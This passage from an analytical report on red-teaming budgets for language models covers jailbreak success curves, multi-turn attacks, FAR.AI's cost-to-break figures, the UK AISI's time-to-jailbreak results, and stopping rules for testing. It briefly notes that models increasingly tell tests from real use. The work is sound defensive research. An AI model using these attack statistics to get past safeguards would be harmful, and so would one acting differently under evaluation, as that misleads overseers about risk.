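Software testers have the same problem with greybox fuzzers, programs that generate test inputs and build on the ones that reached new parts of the code. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that estimators designed for purely random testing substantially underestimate the remaining risk for these programs. The chance of finding a given bug rises as the fuzzer learns, so an engineer who relies on a low estimate could stop testing far too early. Human attackers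 also learn, so for a model that people will attack deliberately, a high Good–Turing estimate of the remaining risk is more reliable than a low one.

Another approach is to measure how the attack success rate rises with the number of attempts and extend the curve. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues sent models many random variations of each harmful request until one worked. With up to 10,000 variations, they succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are old now, but the shape of the curve is still informative. The success rate *S* after *N* attempts approximately followed

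−ln *S* = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants that differ between models. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 10% of requests with ten attempts each and on 30% with a hundred (invented figures). The formula then predicts 53% with a thousand attempts and 72% with ten thousand. If every attempt at every request had the same independent chance of success, 10% at ten attempts would have become 65% at a hundred and practically 100% at a thousand. Real success grows more slowly because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. It does keep growing, though, and a test that stops at ten attempts per request will miss most of it.

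Some failures are too rare to appear even once in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimated the probability that each test query would produce a given bad output. They could do this without ever seeing the output in a sample, because a model assigns a probability to every word it might write. They then measured how the largest of these probabilities grew as they added queries. For example, the worst of 100 queries might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the bad output, and the worst of 1,000 a one-in-100,000 chance. If that trend continued, the worst of 100,000 queries would have a one-in-1,000 chance.

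The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested. The method improves on the rule of three because it uses information about near misses. But the new queries came from the same source as the old ones, so the method is better at predicting accidents among ordinary users than attacks by someone looking for the worst query.

Conversations that continue over several turns give an attacker another way to use repeated attempts. In May 2026, Cisco, the network equipment company, compared single prompts with multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* gives these results:

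| Model | Success with a single prompt | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| Claude models | Low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | Not given | 88% |
| Nova 2 Lite | "Relatively high" | About 8% |

Turning on reasoning roughly halved Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate, so a result for one configuration may be badly wrong for another. More than half of the models had a gap of at least 15 points between the two tests.

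All three of Amazon's Nova models, including Nova 2 Lite, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-turn ones. Extra turns alone can't explain this, because an attacker can always stop after the first. It suggests that the two tests used different requests or tactics, or counted success differently, which may also explain some of the gap for the other models. The multi-turn sample was also fairly small. Cisco ran nearly 7,000 attacks in just over 1,400 conversations, or about 93 conversations per model if it divided them evenly. If each conversation counts as one trial, a measured rate of 25% has a margin of error of about nine points.

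*APort Vault* (2026), a test of whether AI agents make payments they shouldn't, has a similar lesson about averages. Across the six categories of attack it lists for its middle difficulty levels, unauthorised payments went through in 10 of 36,637 single-turn attempts and 130 of 34,913 multi-turn attempts. The multi-turn rate was nearly 14 times the single-turn rate, but 112 of the 130 payments came from one kind of forgery. Without that category, the multi-turn rate was only about twice as high. Reports of such a ratio should break it down by technique, since a developer might be able to remove most of the difference with one repair.

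### Cost to break

A developer can estimate how much money or time an attacker would need to find one failure, instead of how many failures remain. This avoids counting failure classes, and it accounts for attackers learning as they go, because the estimate includes the money or time they spend learning. It also fits OpenAI's aim of making universal jailbreaks slow and expensive to find.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, put dollar prices on this. They assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 put together by an experienced red teamer, on four companies' flagship models.

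The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject. Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each one on eight requests per subject. They tested those that succeeded on at least half of the eight on 24 more requests, and tested those that passed again on all 72. This screening misses few universal jailbreaks, since one that works 75% of the time would fail the first round only about 3% of the time.

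| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 if one exists |

The automated graders probably missed some jailbreaks. An answer counted as a success only if all three graders agreed. Measured against human judgments, they missed 23.6% of the successful answers and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the others. If they miss successful answers at the same rate for every jailbreak, one that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold.

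The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the amount spent by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate for each subject, in which the attacker confirms each promising jailbreak on about 100 requests, stops at the first success, and gets little credit for near-copies. In four of the subjects, this gave between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In biology, the random search found nothing on either model. If the attacker skips the quick screen and tests every combination fully, Grok's figures rise to between $719 and $954. The prices depend on how the attacker works, but the order of the models stayed the same in every version the researchers tried.

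*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that no universal jailbreak turned up for the other two models below an estimated $14,000. The underlying figure, $14,200, comes from the rule of three and isn't the amount FAR.AI spent on each model before giving up. To estimate a cost, FAR.AI divides by the number of successes. When there were none, it divided by about three, the largest expected number of successes consistent with finding none at 95% confidence. The same figure appears wherever the random search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5. It reflects the size of the test, so a model a thousand times harder to break would have received the same score.

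The bound also applies only to an attacker who searches the same way. Such an attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, picks combinations at random, and uses prompts that don't change in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive methods, which they describe as more expensive but particularly effective against the best-defended models. They also tested models only through ordinary chat requests, not as agents, and didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. FAR.AI presents the test as a minimum standard. Failing it shows that a model is weak, but an attacker who adapts might still break a model that passes.

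On the two weaker models, the expert and random search did best in nearly the same subjects, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The researchers conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively instead of finding new ones. Both searches drew on the same 67 techniques, so a developer who used the overlap between their findings to estimate what both had missed would get a number that was much too low.

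Other testers have broken both of the models that passed. Before Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June, 0DIN found that 11 jailbreaks from its catalogue worked on it, compared with 130 on Claude Opus 4.7. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, because 0DIN's search was not limited to jailbreaks that meet FAR.AI's threshold, and Anthropic had added a new classifier by the time FAR.AI ran its test. The evidence on GPT-5.6 is more telling. Penligent, a security company, cites OpenAI's system card as saying that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the attacks that the Institute reported, but the Institute expected further red teaming to uncover similar ones. A few weeks later, none of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations broke the model.

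OpenAI says it had by then used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. If experts could still find them within hours, either the automated search was missing something that people notice, or the experts started with better information.

### Time to jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures the effort needed to break a model's safeguards in expert hours. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Using a publicly known jailbreak, an expert needed ten minutes to break the older model's safeguards against biological misuse. Breaking the newer model's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. The Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

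More recent tests don't clearly continue the trend. The Institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, the latest figure is Penligent's "within hours". Jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 took hours for single exchanges and days for longer agent tasks. These results don't show that safeguards have stopped improving, because they mostly concern hacking, while the seven-hour figure concerns biology, where the Institute says defences are strongest.

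How hard a model is to break depends heavily on the company that made it and the subject of the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. The Institute found little relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097), so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will resist attack better. The Institute attributes most of the variation to how much work the company put into its defences.

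A single expert's time is also a very rough measurement. If one expert succeeds after seven hours, and the chance of success is the same in every hour, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about two hours to 277. A fortyfold difference between two models is probably real, since one was broken with a jailbreak that was already public, but a difference between six hours and seven is no evidence that one model is harder to break. Several experts should attack each model separately, and the developer should report all their times, including how long people tried before giving up.

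The Institute's experts have had advantages that most attackers lack. OpenAI says it gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some guardrails, its internal policies on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the monitors that check for such misuse. It also switched off some safeguards so that the experts could attack others separately. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer, but an attacker who can copy a finished jailbreak needs neither skill nor time. The number of hours to break a safeguard measures how long it might hold before the first capable person gets through, and protection after that depends on how quickly the developer notices.

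### What a clean result permits a developer to claim

Kaur's main argument is that testing can establish some claims about safety and not others, and that a developer can calculate which before it runs a test. The calculation compares the hypothesis that the model fails at some worrying rate with the hypothesis that it fails at half that rate. A clean result is more likely under the second, and the ratio of the two likelihoods is the factor by which the result should shift a reader's odds. With 520 independent prompts and a worrying rate of 1%, a clean result shifts the odds towards the safer hypothesis by a factor of almost 14. With a worrying rate of 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3, which is hardly any evidence.

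| What the developer wants from a clean result | Prompts needed for a rate of 1% | For 0.1% | For 0.01% | For 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a 5% chance that a model with this rate passes | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The size of the shift the developer needs depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it would be a hundred times as bad, and the two hypotheses seem equally likely beforehand, release is justified only by a shift of at least a hundredfold. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common failures but far too small for rare catastrophic ones. For the rare ones, Kaur recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

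By this calculation, if the worrying failure rate is 1%, one failure in 520 prompts is evidence for the safer hypothesis, because a model with that rate would have failed about five times. This reasoning is correct if the developer cares about the rate. But if the developer wants to know whether anyone can get the model to explain a nerve agent, one reproduced success shows that someone can, and no number of refusals can show that nobody can. The same is true for a developer looking for universal jailbreaks.

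An expert campaign can provide far stronger evidence than a list of prompts. Kaur describes a hypothetical campaign that breaks 90% of models with weak safeguards and 10% of models with strong ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model's safeguards are strong rise ninefold, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts at a worrying rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also broke 85% of models with strong safeguards, its failure would raise those odds by a factor of only 1.5. A red team's failure can therefore be weak evidence even if the team breaks most models with weak safeguards.

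A developer can measure the first rate by sending the team a known weak model without warning, which is another use for planted flaws. The second rate is harder to measure because no model is known to be strong. Kaur suggests using a cautious upper limit instead, and notes that developers almost never report even the first rate.

When an expert makes a hundred attempts to break a model, each building on the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial. The four private firms that tested GPT-6 Astra without finding a qualifying jailbreak provide at most four trials. Four trials without a success rule out only success rates above 53%, at 95% confidence. On that evidence alone, another equally good firm could have had an even chance of finding a qualifying jailbreak.

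These calculations don't apply if the model behaves differently during tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The detection rate from a weak comparison model would be too optimistic for such a model. A clean result on one set of prompts also gives no upper bound on the failure rate for different prompts. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with about 9,000 real conversations and found little resemblance, though most of the conversations were ordinary. Nobody has published a large collection of prompts from real attackers.

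When red teaming finds nothing, the developer should report who searched, how long they had, what access they had, and what they would have found in a weaker model. For example, suppose six separate teams each spent two weeks on a model with its production safeguards on, and none found a universal jailbreak for biology. Similar teams had broken last year's safeguards in five of six campaigns. The developer could reasonably claim that the new safeguards are harder to break in two weeks and that such a team's chance of success is probably below 39%, but not that the model will stay unbroken. If the true chance were only 5%, a hundred similar teams working independently after launch would have a 99% chance of finding at least one jailbreak.

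## Setting the size of the budget

Developers nearly always learn something from more testing, so they have to stop before they have found everything. The usual economic answer is to keep testing until the expected harm that another hour would remove is worth no more than the cost of that hour, including the cost of delaying the launch. This rule is hard to apply, mainly because developers can only roughly guess the expected harm.

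### Where the rule comes from

Statisticians derived a version of the rule for ordinary software in the 1980s. Dalal and Mallows published exact stopping rules in 1988, and *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) works through one. In *Some graphical aids for deciding when to stop testing software* (1990), Dalal and Mallows weigh the cost of more testing, including the lost opportunity to release, against the cost of releasing, including unhappy customers and repairs in the field.

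Suppose each undiscovered bug has the same chance *μ* of turning up on any day of testing. If *R* bugs remain, tomorrow's testing will find about *μR* of them. Each bug found before release saves *c*, the extra cost of repairing it later, and the day of testing costs *f*. Another day is worthwhile while

*μ* × *R* × *c* > *f*

so the company should stop when about *f*/(*cμ*) bugs remain. In the worked example, a simulated program has 1,250 bugs, each with about a 1.9% chance of turning up on a given day, and a day of testing costs as much as five late repairs. The company should stop after 82 days, when testers have found 989 bugs and an estimated 261 remain. If a day of testing cost only as much as one late repair, the same formula would extend testing to about 166 days and leave about 52 bugs.

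This version of the rule assumes every bug causes the same loss, which is a poor assumption for jailbreaks. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, model expected loss directly. In their model, a firm's spending on security lowers the chance of a breach, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm should spend until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by a dollar. For two broad families of curves relating spending to the chance of a breach, they prove that the best amount is never more than about 37% of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing. This figure is an upper limit for those curves, though people sometimes treat it as a rule of thumb. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it holds for other curves, and they note that fixed start-up costs can push the total higher.

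Another of their results is more useful for dividing a budget between subjects. For a potential loss of $400,000, one of their curves implies that a firm should spend nothing if the chance of a breach is below about 10% or above about 70%. Spending gains little when the chance is low, and any affordable amount makes too little difference when it is high. By the same reasoning, if testers find a new jailbreak every hour in one subject, it may be better to move them to another subject until engineers have a stronger safeguard ready.

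Both rules depend on how quickly the returns to testing diminish. Brady, Anderson and Ball explain in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, first presented in 1996, why the failure rate of a large program falls roughly as 1/*t*, where *t* is the amount of testing. The chance that any one bug survives falls exponentially with testing, but a large program has bugs that cause failures at very different rates. Take a hypothetical program with four bugs, which cause failures in one test in 10, one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. After 100 random tests, if testers fix each bug they find, the most common bug is almost certainly gone and the next probably is too. The expected failure rate is then about 0.47%, and after 1,000 tests it is about 0.046%. Each tenfold increase in testing removes roughly one more bug and cuts the failure rate to about a tenth.

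A company has to test a program for at least 10,000 hours to get it to run for 10,000 hours between failures. Brady and colleagues also observe that a new tester often quickly finds several important bugs in software that another team has already tested. A team that has stopped finding bugs may therefore have found only the ones its own methods can detect.

Their result assumes that engineers remove the bugs that testers find. Brady and colleagues say the analysis is similar when corrections are 85% effective, but repairs to a language model can be much less effective than that.

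### A worked budget

In this invented case, a model's jailbreaks would cause $20 million of expected harm if nobody tested it. After *h* hours, testers have found the failure classes responsible for *h*/(500 + *h*) of that harm, so they find half of it in the first 500 hours. Fixes then remove a share *φ* of the harm from those classes (the fix efficacy). The expected harm that remains is

$20 million × [1 − *φh*/(500 + *h*)]

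If fixes are perfect, this falls almost as 1/*h* once *h* is large, as in Brady and colleagues' result. An hour costs $300, and for now delay costs nothing. The harm removed by the next hour is $20 million × *φ* × 500/(500 + *h*)². Setting this equal to $300 and solving for *h* gives

*h* = √($20 million × *φ* × 500/$300) − 500

| | Perfect fixes (*φ* = 1) | Weak fixes (*φ* = 0.4) | Weak fixes, and no repair after launch |
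|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without testing | $20m | $20m | $60m |
| Best number of hours | 5,270 | 3,150 | 5,820 |
| Cost of those hours | $1.6m | $0.9m | $1.7m |
| Harm removed | $18.3m | $6.9m | $22.1m |
| Harm remaining | $1.7m | $13.1m | $37.9m |

In the last column, the harm triples because nobody can repair a failure after release. This makes searching more valuable, since problems can only be fixed if testers find them beforehand. But engineers can only partly solve the problems testers find, which lowers the value of searching by roughly the same amount.

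The rule sets how long to test, but not whether to release the model afterwards. A developer in the last column could test for the right number of hours and still be left with $37.9 million of expected harm. If the launch is worth less than that, it shouldn't go ahead.

When fixes are weak, improving them is often a better use of money than searching more. Starting from 3,150 hours with *φ* = 0.4, doubling the search would cost another $945,000 and remove about $510,000 of harm. Raising *φ* to 0.5 would remove about $1.7 million of harm, so the developer should be willing to pay engineers up to that amount for the improvement. Broader repairs also reduce the number of tests needed. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives a formula for how many random tests it takes to repair every attack on a list. For 1,000 attacks in ten equal groups,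 the average is about 7,500 tests if each repair blocks only the attack that testers found, and about 29 if it blocks the whole group. Both figures assume that repairs work and that later updates don't undo them, which developers have to check by retesting.

Accounting for the cost of delay makes the best search considerably shorter. Suppose the testers work a combined 100 hours a day and each day's delay costs $50,000 in lost revenue and lost benefits to users. That adds $500 to the cost of each hour, and with *φ* = 0.4 the best search falls from 3,150 hours to about 1,740, which takes 17 days. If the developer doubles the team, delay adds only $250 an hour, and the best search is about 2,200 hours, which takes 11 days. A larger team therefore lets the developer test more and launch sooner, provided that the testers don't duplicate each other's work. Brady and colleagues also recommend having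 different testers work in parallel, because each will find bugs more often than if they worked one after another.

### How fragile the answer is

Few developers could justify their estimate of any of these inputs to within a factor of two, and some estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten. The table below changes one input at a time, starting from the case with weak fixes and no cost of delay.

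| Change | Best number of hours |
|---|---|
| None | 3,150 |
| Expected harm is $2m | 650 |
| Expected harm is $200m | 11,050 |
| Fix efficacy is 0.1 | 1,330 |
| Testers find half the harm in 50 hours | 1,100 |
| Testers find half the harm in 5,000 hours | 6,550 |
| Testers find half the harm in 30,000 hours | 0 |

The square root in the formula makes the budget less sensitive to the harm estimate. When the harm rises a hundredfold, from $2 million to $200 million, the hours rise seventeenfold. The last three rows show that a harder search justifies a larger budget only up to a point. When failures are very hard to find, even the first hour costs more than it is worth. However hard the search is, the best budget in this example never exceeds $2 million, a quarter of the $8 million of harm that the fixes could remove. A quarter is also Gordon and Loeb's limit for this curve.

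The best search length also depends on the shape of the curve. If the remaining harm that fixes could remove halved with every 500 hours of testing, the first 500 hours would give the same result, but the best search length would be about 2,600 hours. With perfect fixes, the gap between the two curves would be wider, at 3,270 hours for this curve and 5,270 for the earlier one. A developer can't tell from early results which curve it is on, so it has to keep updating the estimate as testing continues.

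Underestimating harm costs a developer more than overestimating it by the same factor. Suppose a developer expects $20 million of harm and tests for 3,150 hours. If the true figure is $2 million, it will be about $0.5 million worse off than if it had known. If the true figure is $200 million, it will be about $5 million worse off. A developer that thinks these two extremes are equally likely should use their average, $101 million, and test for about 7,700 hours. If it used the middle figure of $20 million instead, it would test for less than half as long as it should.

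The right budget also depends on whose harm is counted. In Gordon and Loeb's model the loss falls on the firm, but a jailbreak mostly harms people outside it. If the developer expects to bear a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, the best budget for the developer is 650 hours, even though 3,150 would be best for everybody.

### Releasing early and repairing later

Software companies often release products with bugs they could have found. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, explain why this can make sense. A patch costs about the same to write whether a thousand people or a million use the program, and almost nothing to distribute, so a company can launch early and spread the cost of repair over a larger market later. A car company, by contrast, has to pay to repair each car. Arora and colleagues also find that when two software firms compete,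 the one offering customers more value launches earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but invests more in patching.

The published version of *Sell First, Fix Later* finds that a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. That conclusion may not carry over to jailbreaks, because the victim of an attack that a model made possible may never have used the model, whereas customers who put up with a buggy word processor at least get to use it.

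Like the online shop, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair it for everybody at once. *Patching the Cloud* studies the closest software comparison, vendors that host their own software. In the paper's model, such a vendor bears a larger share of the costs of defects, yet it does best to release earlier, with more defects, and to patch a smaller proportion of them. So a developer that bears more of the cost of its failures won't necessarily be more careful before launch.

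Majumdar and Chavan work out how far quick repair can replace testing. In their model, a developer first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing them. An attacker sees this choice and decides how hard to search. If the developer finds the flaw first, the attack never happens, but if the attacker does, he profits until the developer repairs it. He gives up when the rate at which the developer finds flaws, multiplied by the rate at which it repairs them, reaches a certain threshold. Doubling the speed of repair therefore halves the rate of discovery needed to deter him. To take invented figures, if repairs take ten days and the developer has to find a flaw within an average of 20 days, cutting repairs to five days would allow it an average of 40. Below the threshold, better testing can at first make the attacker search harder, because he has less time to find the flaw first,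 but it never improves his chance of doing so.

A developer can reasonably test a hosted model less before launch, but only if it can fix the model quickly and the harm is slow enough to interrupt. For example, updating a classifier doesn't help someone whose data has already been stolen.

### Models that the developer cannot recall

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anybody can download and run. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that releasing one is irreversible. The developer can publish an improved version but can't make anyone use it, and people who want to exploit a weakness have good reason to keep the old one.

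The tripled harm in the worked budget is meant for open-weight models. Imagine a jailbreak that would do harm at a steady rate over two years. If the model is hosted, the developer notices the jailbreak after 30 days, and from then on a new classifier and account bans prevent 70% of the harm. The total is 240 days' worth of harm (30 + 0.3 × 700). With an open-weight model it would be 730 days' worth, or about three times as much. Seger and colleagues count outside scrutiny among the benefits of openness, and the multiplier would be smaller if outsiders who examined the open model helped potential victims protect themselves.

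Irreversibility makes searching more valuable only if the developer's fixes survive the release. Seger and colleagues warned in 2023 that users can get around an open model's safeguards or remove them with further training, and that no method could reliably prevent this. If further training removes nearly all of the fixes' benefit, so that *φ* is 0.05, the best search length falls to about 1,740 hours even when the expected harm is $60 million. If *φ* is zero, paying people to find jailbreaks so that they can be patched is pointless. The developer should instead spend the money on measuring what the model can do without its safeguards, because the result can still affect whether to publish the weights.

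A developer can also postpone releasing the weights, which is irreversible. Seger and colleagues recommend staged release as one alternative to immediate open release. The developer might run the model on its own servers for six months, see what people manage to do with it, and then decide whether to release the weights. The drawback is that researchers and small companies have to wait for a model they can study and modify freely.

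### Testing that changes the release decision

The worked budget counts only the harm that fixes remove, but a finding can also prevent a bad launch. In the earlier example, a jailbreak that nobody could repair turned a $10 million gain from a general release into a $5 million loss, but only reduced the gain from a release to vetted users from $6 million to $5 million. If the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that such a jailbreak exists, the general release is worth $7 million on average and the restricted one $5.8 million, so without testing it would choose the general release. If a red team finds the jailbreak, the developer can switch to the restricted release and be $10 million better off. A red team that would find the jailbreak 70% of the time if it exists has a 14% chance of causing that switch, so the test is worth $1.4 million before its own cost, even though *φ* is zero.

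Now suppose the developer puts the chance that the jailbreak exists at 60%. Without testing, it would choose the restricted release, and only a clean result could change its mind. A clean result from the same red team would still leave a 31% chance, and the restricted release would still be the better choice, so the test is worth nothing. A clean result from a team that would find the jailbreak 90% of the time would lower the chance to 13%, which is low enough to justify a general release, so that team's test would be worth $1 million.

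An hour-by-hour rule can fail when the first hours of red teaming can't change the launch decision on their own. Those hours appear worthless, so a developer following the rule would never start. The developer should instead compare complete campaigns of different sizes and ask which results from each would change the decision.

### Attackers who switch models

A repair prevents less harm if the people it blocks can use another company's model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes a related adjustment. It estimates the risk with the model on the market, then subtracts the risk that would exist if the developer had never released it.

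Suppose half of the attackers blocked by a fix switch to a weaker model and do 80% as much harm with it. The fix then prevents only 60% of the harm it appears to prevent, and the best search length in the worked budget falls from 3,150 hours to about 2,330. This switching is plausible because FAR.AI found that some flagship models are much cheaper to break than others.

Deducting the harm that attackers could do with rival models is convenient for any company that wants to spend less on testing. The deduction doesn't apply to a model with capabilities that no other model has, and jailbreaks of such a model are the most dangerous. It also makes each developer's budget depend on how careless its rivals are. If all developers make the deduction, all of them will test too little, and each can blame the others. A developer should calculate its budget with and without the deduction, and record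 which rival models attackers would use. If those models become harder to misuse, the deduction should shrink.

### Catastrophic harm and the required cost to break

The formula is least helpful for rare disasters. If estimates of the expected harm from biological misuse ran from $20 million to $200 billion, the best search would take anywhere from 3,150 to about 365,000 hours and cost from under $1 million to over $100 million. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model because it assumes that a firm cares only about the average outcome. Kaur found that existing benchmarks are far too small for harms this rare, so testing can't narrow the range much.

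One alternative is to set a limit on risk in advance and require the developer to show that it has met the limit. In the procedure that Clymer and colleagues describe, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red teamers try to get the model to answer them. The developer records how long this takes and adds time for every account it would have banned. It then estimates how much these delays would reduce the number of successful attacks, given how long attackers are willing to work. If the estimated risk is above the limit, the developer doesn't release the model. Testing continues after launch, and the developer has a month to respond if the risk starts to approach the limit.

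Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to see whether responding within a month was quick enough. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because the attackers they considered need a long time to carry out an attack. They acknowledge that the procedure may not work for harms that take only a few days. They also call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It needs estimates of how many people will attempt an attack and how much damage each successful attack would do.

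A simpler requirement, which avoids those estimates, is a minimum cost for finding a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues' procedure is designed for novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so a developer might require that a universal jailbreak cost more than that to find. If every dollar spent has the same chance of producing a jailbreak, the rule of three implies that red teamers must spend about three times the required cost without success to support the claim at 95% confidence. That is $90,000 for one method of attack in one subject, or $1.35 million for three methods in each of five subjects.

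Current models might well fail. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed about seven hours to break the newer of the two models they tested, which would cost only about $2,100 at $300 an hour. A novice would take longer, and account bans would add further delay, but a developer would have to measure those effects before relying on them. If it couldn't show that they raised the cost enough, it would have to restrict access to the model.

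### Choosing between the two approaches

The marginal rule's main advantage is that it treats testing as one use of money among several. A developer can use it to decide when to move people from finding flaws to fixing them, and to recognize that a slightly safer model may not be worth a month's delay. Its weakness is that a developer can justify almost any budget by choosing suitable estimates, and the people who choose them usually want to launch. Outsiders can't easily check a harm estimate, but they can repeat an attempt to break the model for less than $30,000.

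That makes a required cost to break better suited to promises made to a government or the public. But someone has to choose the figure, and a developer can meet it more easily by hiring testers who use only weak methods. The figure also doesn't depend on how many attackers there are or what they could do after breaking in. If the figure is too high, the developer may spend far more than the protection is worth. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, a developer should pay for complete deterrence only when testing is cheap compared with the loss it prevents, and otherwise accept that some attacks will succeed. That conclusion is reasonable for stolen passwords but much harder to accept for a pandemic, because society can't treat even one as a routine loss.

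It makes sense to use the marginal rule for frequent, limited harms and a required cost to break for catastrophic ones. Any legal minimum for testing comes before either calculation.

### A stopping procedure

The developer should write the procedure down before testing starts, because by the end of testing the launch date will be close and everyone will know which answer is convenient. The following version uses the invented figures from the worked budget, for the case where fixes are weak and each day of delay costs $50,000.

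1. Sort the possible harms into ordinary and catastrophic ones, and give each group its own budget, so that a long list of minor findings can't use up the time meant for biology.

2. Record a low, average and high estimate of the expected harm, the fix efficacy measured in earlier retests, the cost of an hour and the cost of a day's delay. Name the person responsible for each estimate. Pay for enough testing to cover the average case, and reserve money for the high one.

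3. For ordinary harms, test in blocks of 200 hours. A block costs $60,000 in testers' time and $100,000 in delay, and fixes remove only 40% of the harm from what testers find. To pay for itself, a block therefore has to find new failure classes with at least $400,000 of expected harm between them. Stop when the estimate for the next block is below that figure twice in a row. Base the estimate on several blocks together, because a single quiet one may be luck.

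4. Before accepting that result, give the model to a team that has not worked on it. If the new team quickly finds serious failures, the old team had run out of ideas, and testing should continue.

5. For catastrophic harms, stop only when each planned method of attack has used three times the required cost to break without success. Any success leads to a repair and a new search from zero. Limit the number of these rounds in advance. A model that costs exactly $30,000 to break has a 5% chance of surviving a $90,000 search, but if the developer repairs it without real improvement and tries ten times, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once.

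6. Decide which changes to the model require new testing. Dalal and McIntosh (1994), in *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code*, criticise the common assumption that software stays frozen during testing, and AI developers often go on training a model while red teamers work on it. A new version should at least repeat the old attacks and get some hours of fresh searching. If the developer has retrained the model's refusals, the search for catastrophic failures should start again.

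7. State what happens if the money or time runs out before testing meets the stopping conditions. The default should be a delay or a release to vetted users, since an unfinished test is not a clean result. Anyone who wants to override this should have to sign a dated explanation, and that person should not be the one responsible for the launch date.

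## Dividing the work among staff, software, experts and the crowd

The worked budget used a flat rate of $300 per hour of testing, but a virologist's hour costs much more than a crowd worker's, and the two will find different failures. After setting the total budget, a developer has to decide how to split it among staff, software, experts and the crowd.

Nobody appears to have tried all the main sources of testing on the same model, so the comparison below rests mostly on reasoning about how each one works.

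| Source | Good at finding | Main cost | Time to start | What it needs to know | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal staff | Weak points in how the safeguards fit together | Salaries, whatever they find | Same day | Little that they don't know already | Failures that rest on assumptions they share with the engineers |
| Automated attackers | Variants of known attacks, in bulk | Computing, and people to check the output | Hours, once somebody has built the system | A list of harms and a definition of failure | New kinds of failure, and harm that the judging model can't recognise |
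| Contracted experts | Ways past strong safeguards, and whether a harmful answer would work | High fees | Weeks, for contracts and vetting | Confidential policies and often the design of the safeguards | Anything outside their subject |
| Crowd workers | Everyday failures, such as insults, bias and bad advice | Low pay per attempt, but a lot of review | Days | A simple task with clear examples | Failures that take special knowledge or long effort |
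| Open contests | Methods that nobody at the company thought of | Prizes and triage | Weeks, to write and test the rules | Rules that attackers can read too | Anything the rules don't reward |

It makes sense to try the cheap sources of testing first, because they sometimes make expert testing unnecessary. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98–100% of the time in every high-risk subject they tested. A public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked unchanged. A developer with results like these should pay engineers to fix the safeguards, since experts could only confirm that they don't work.

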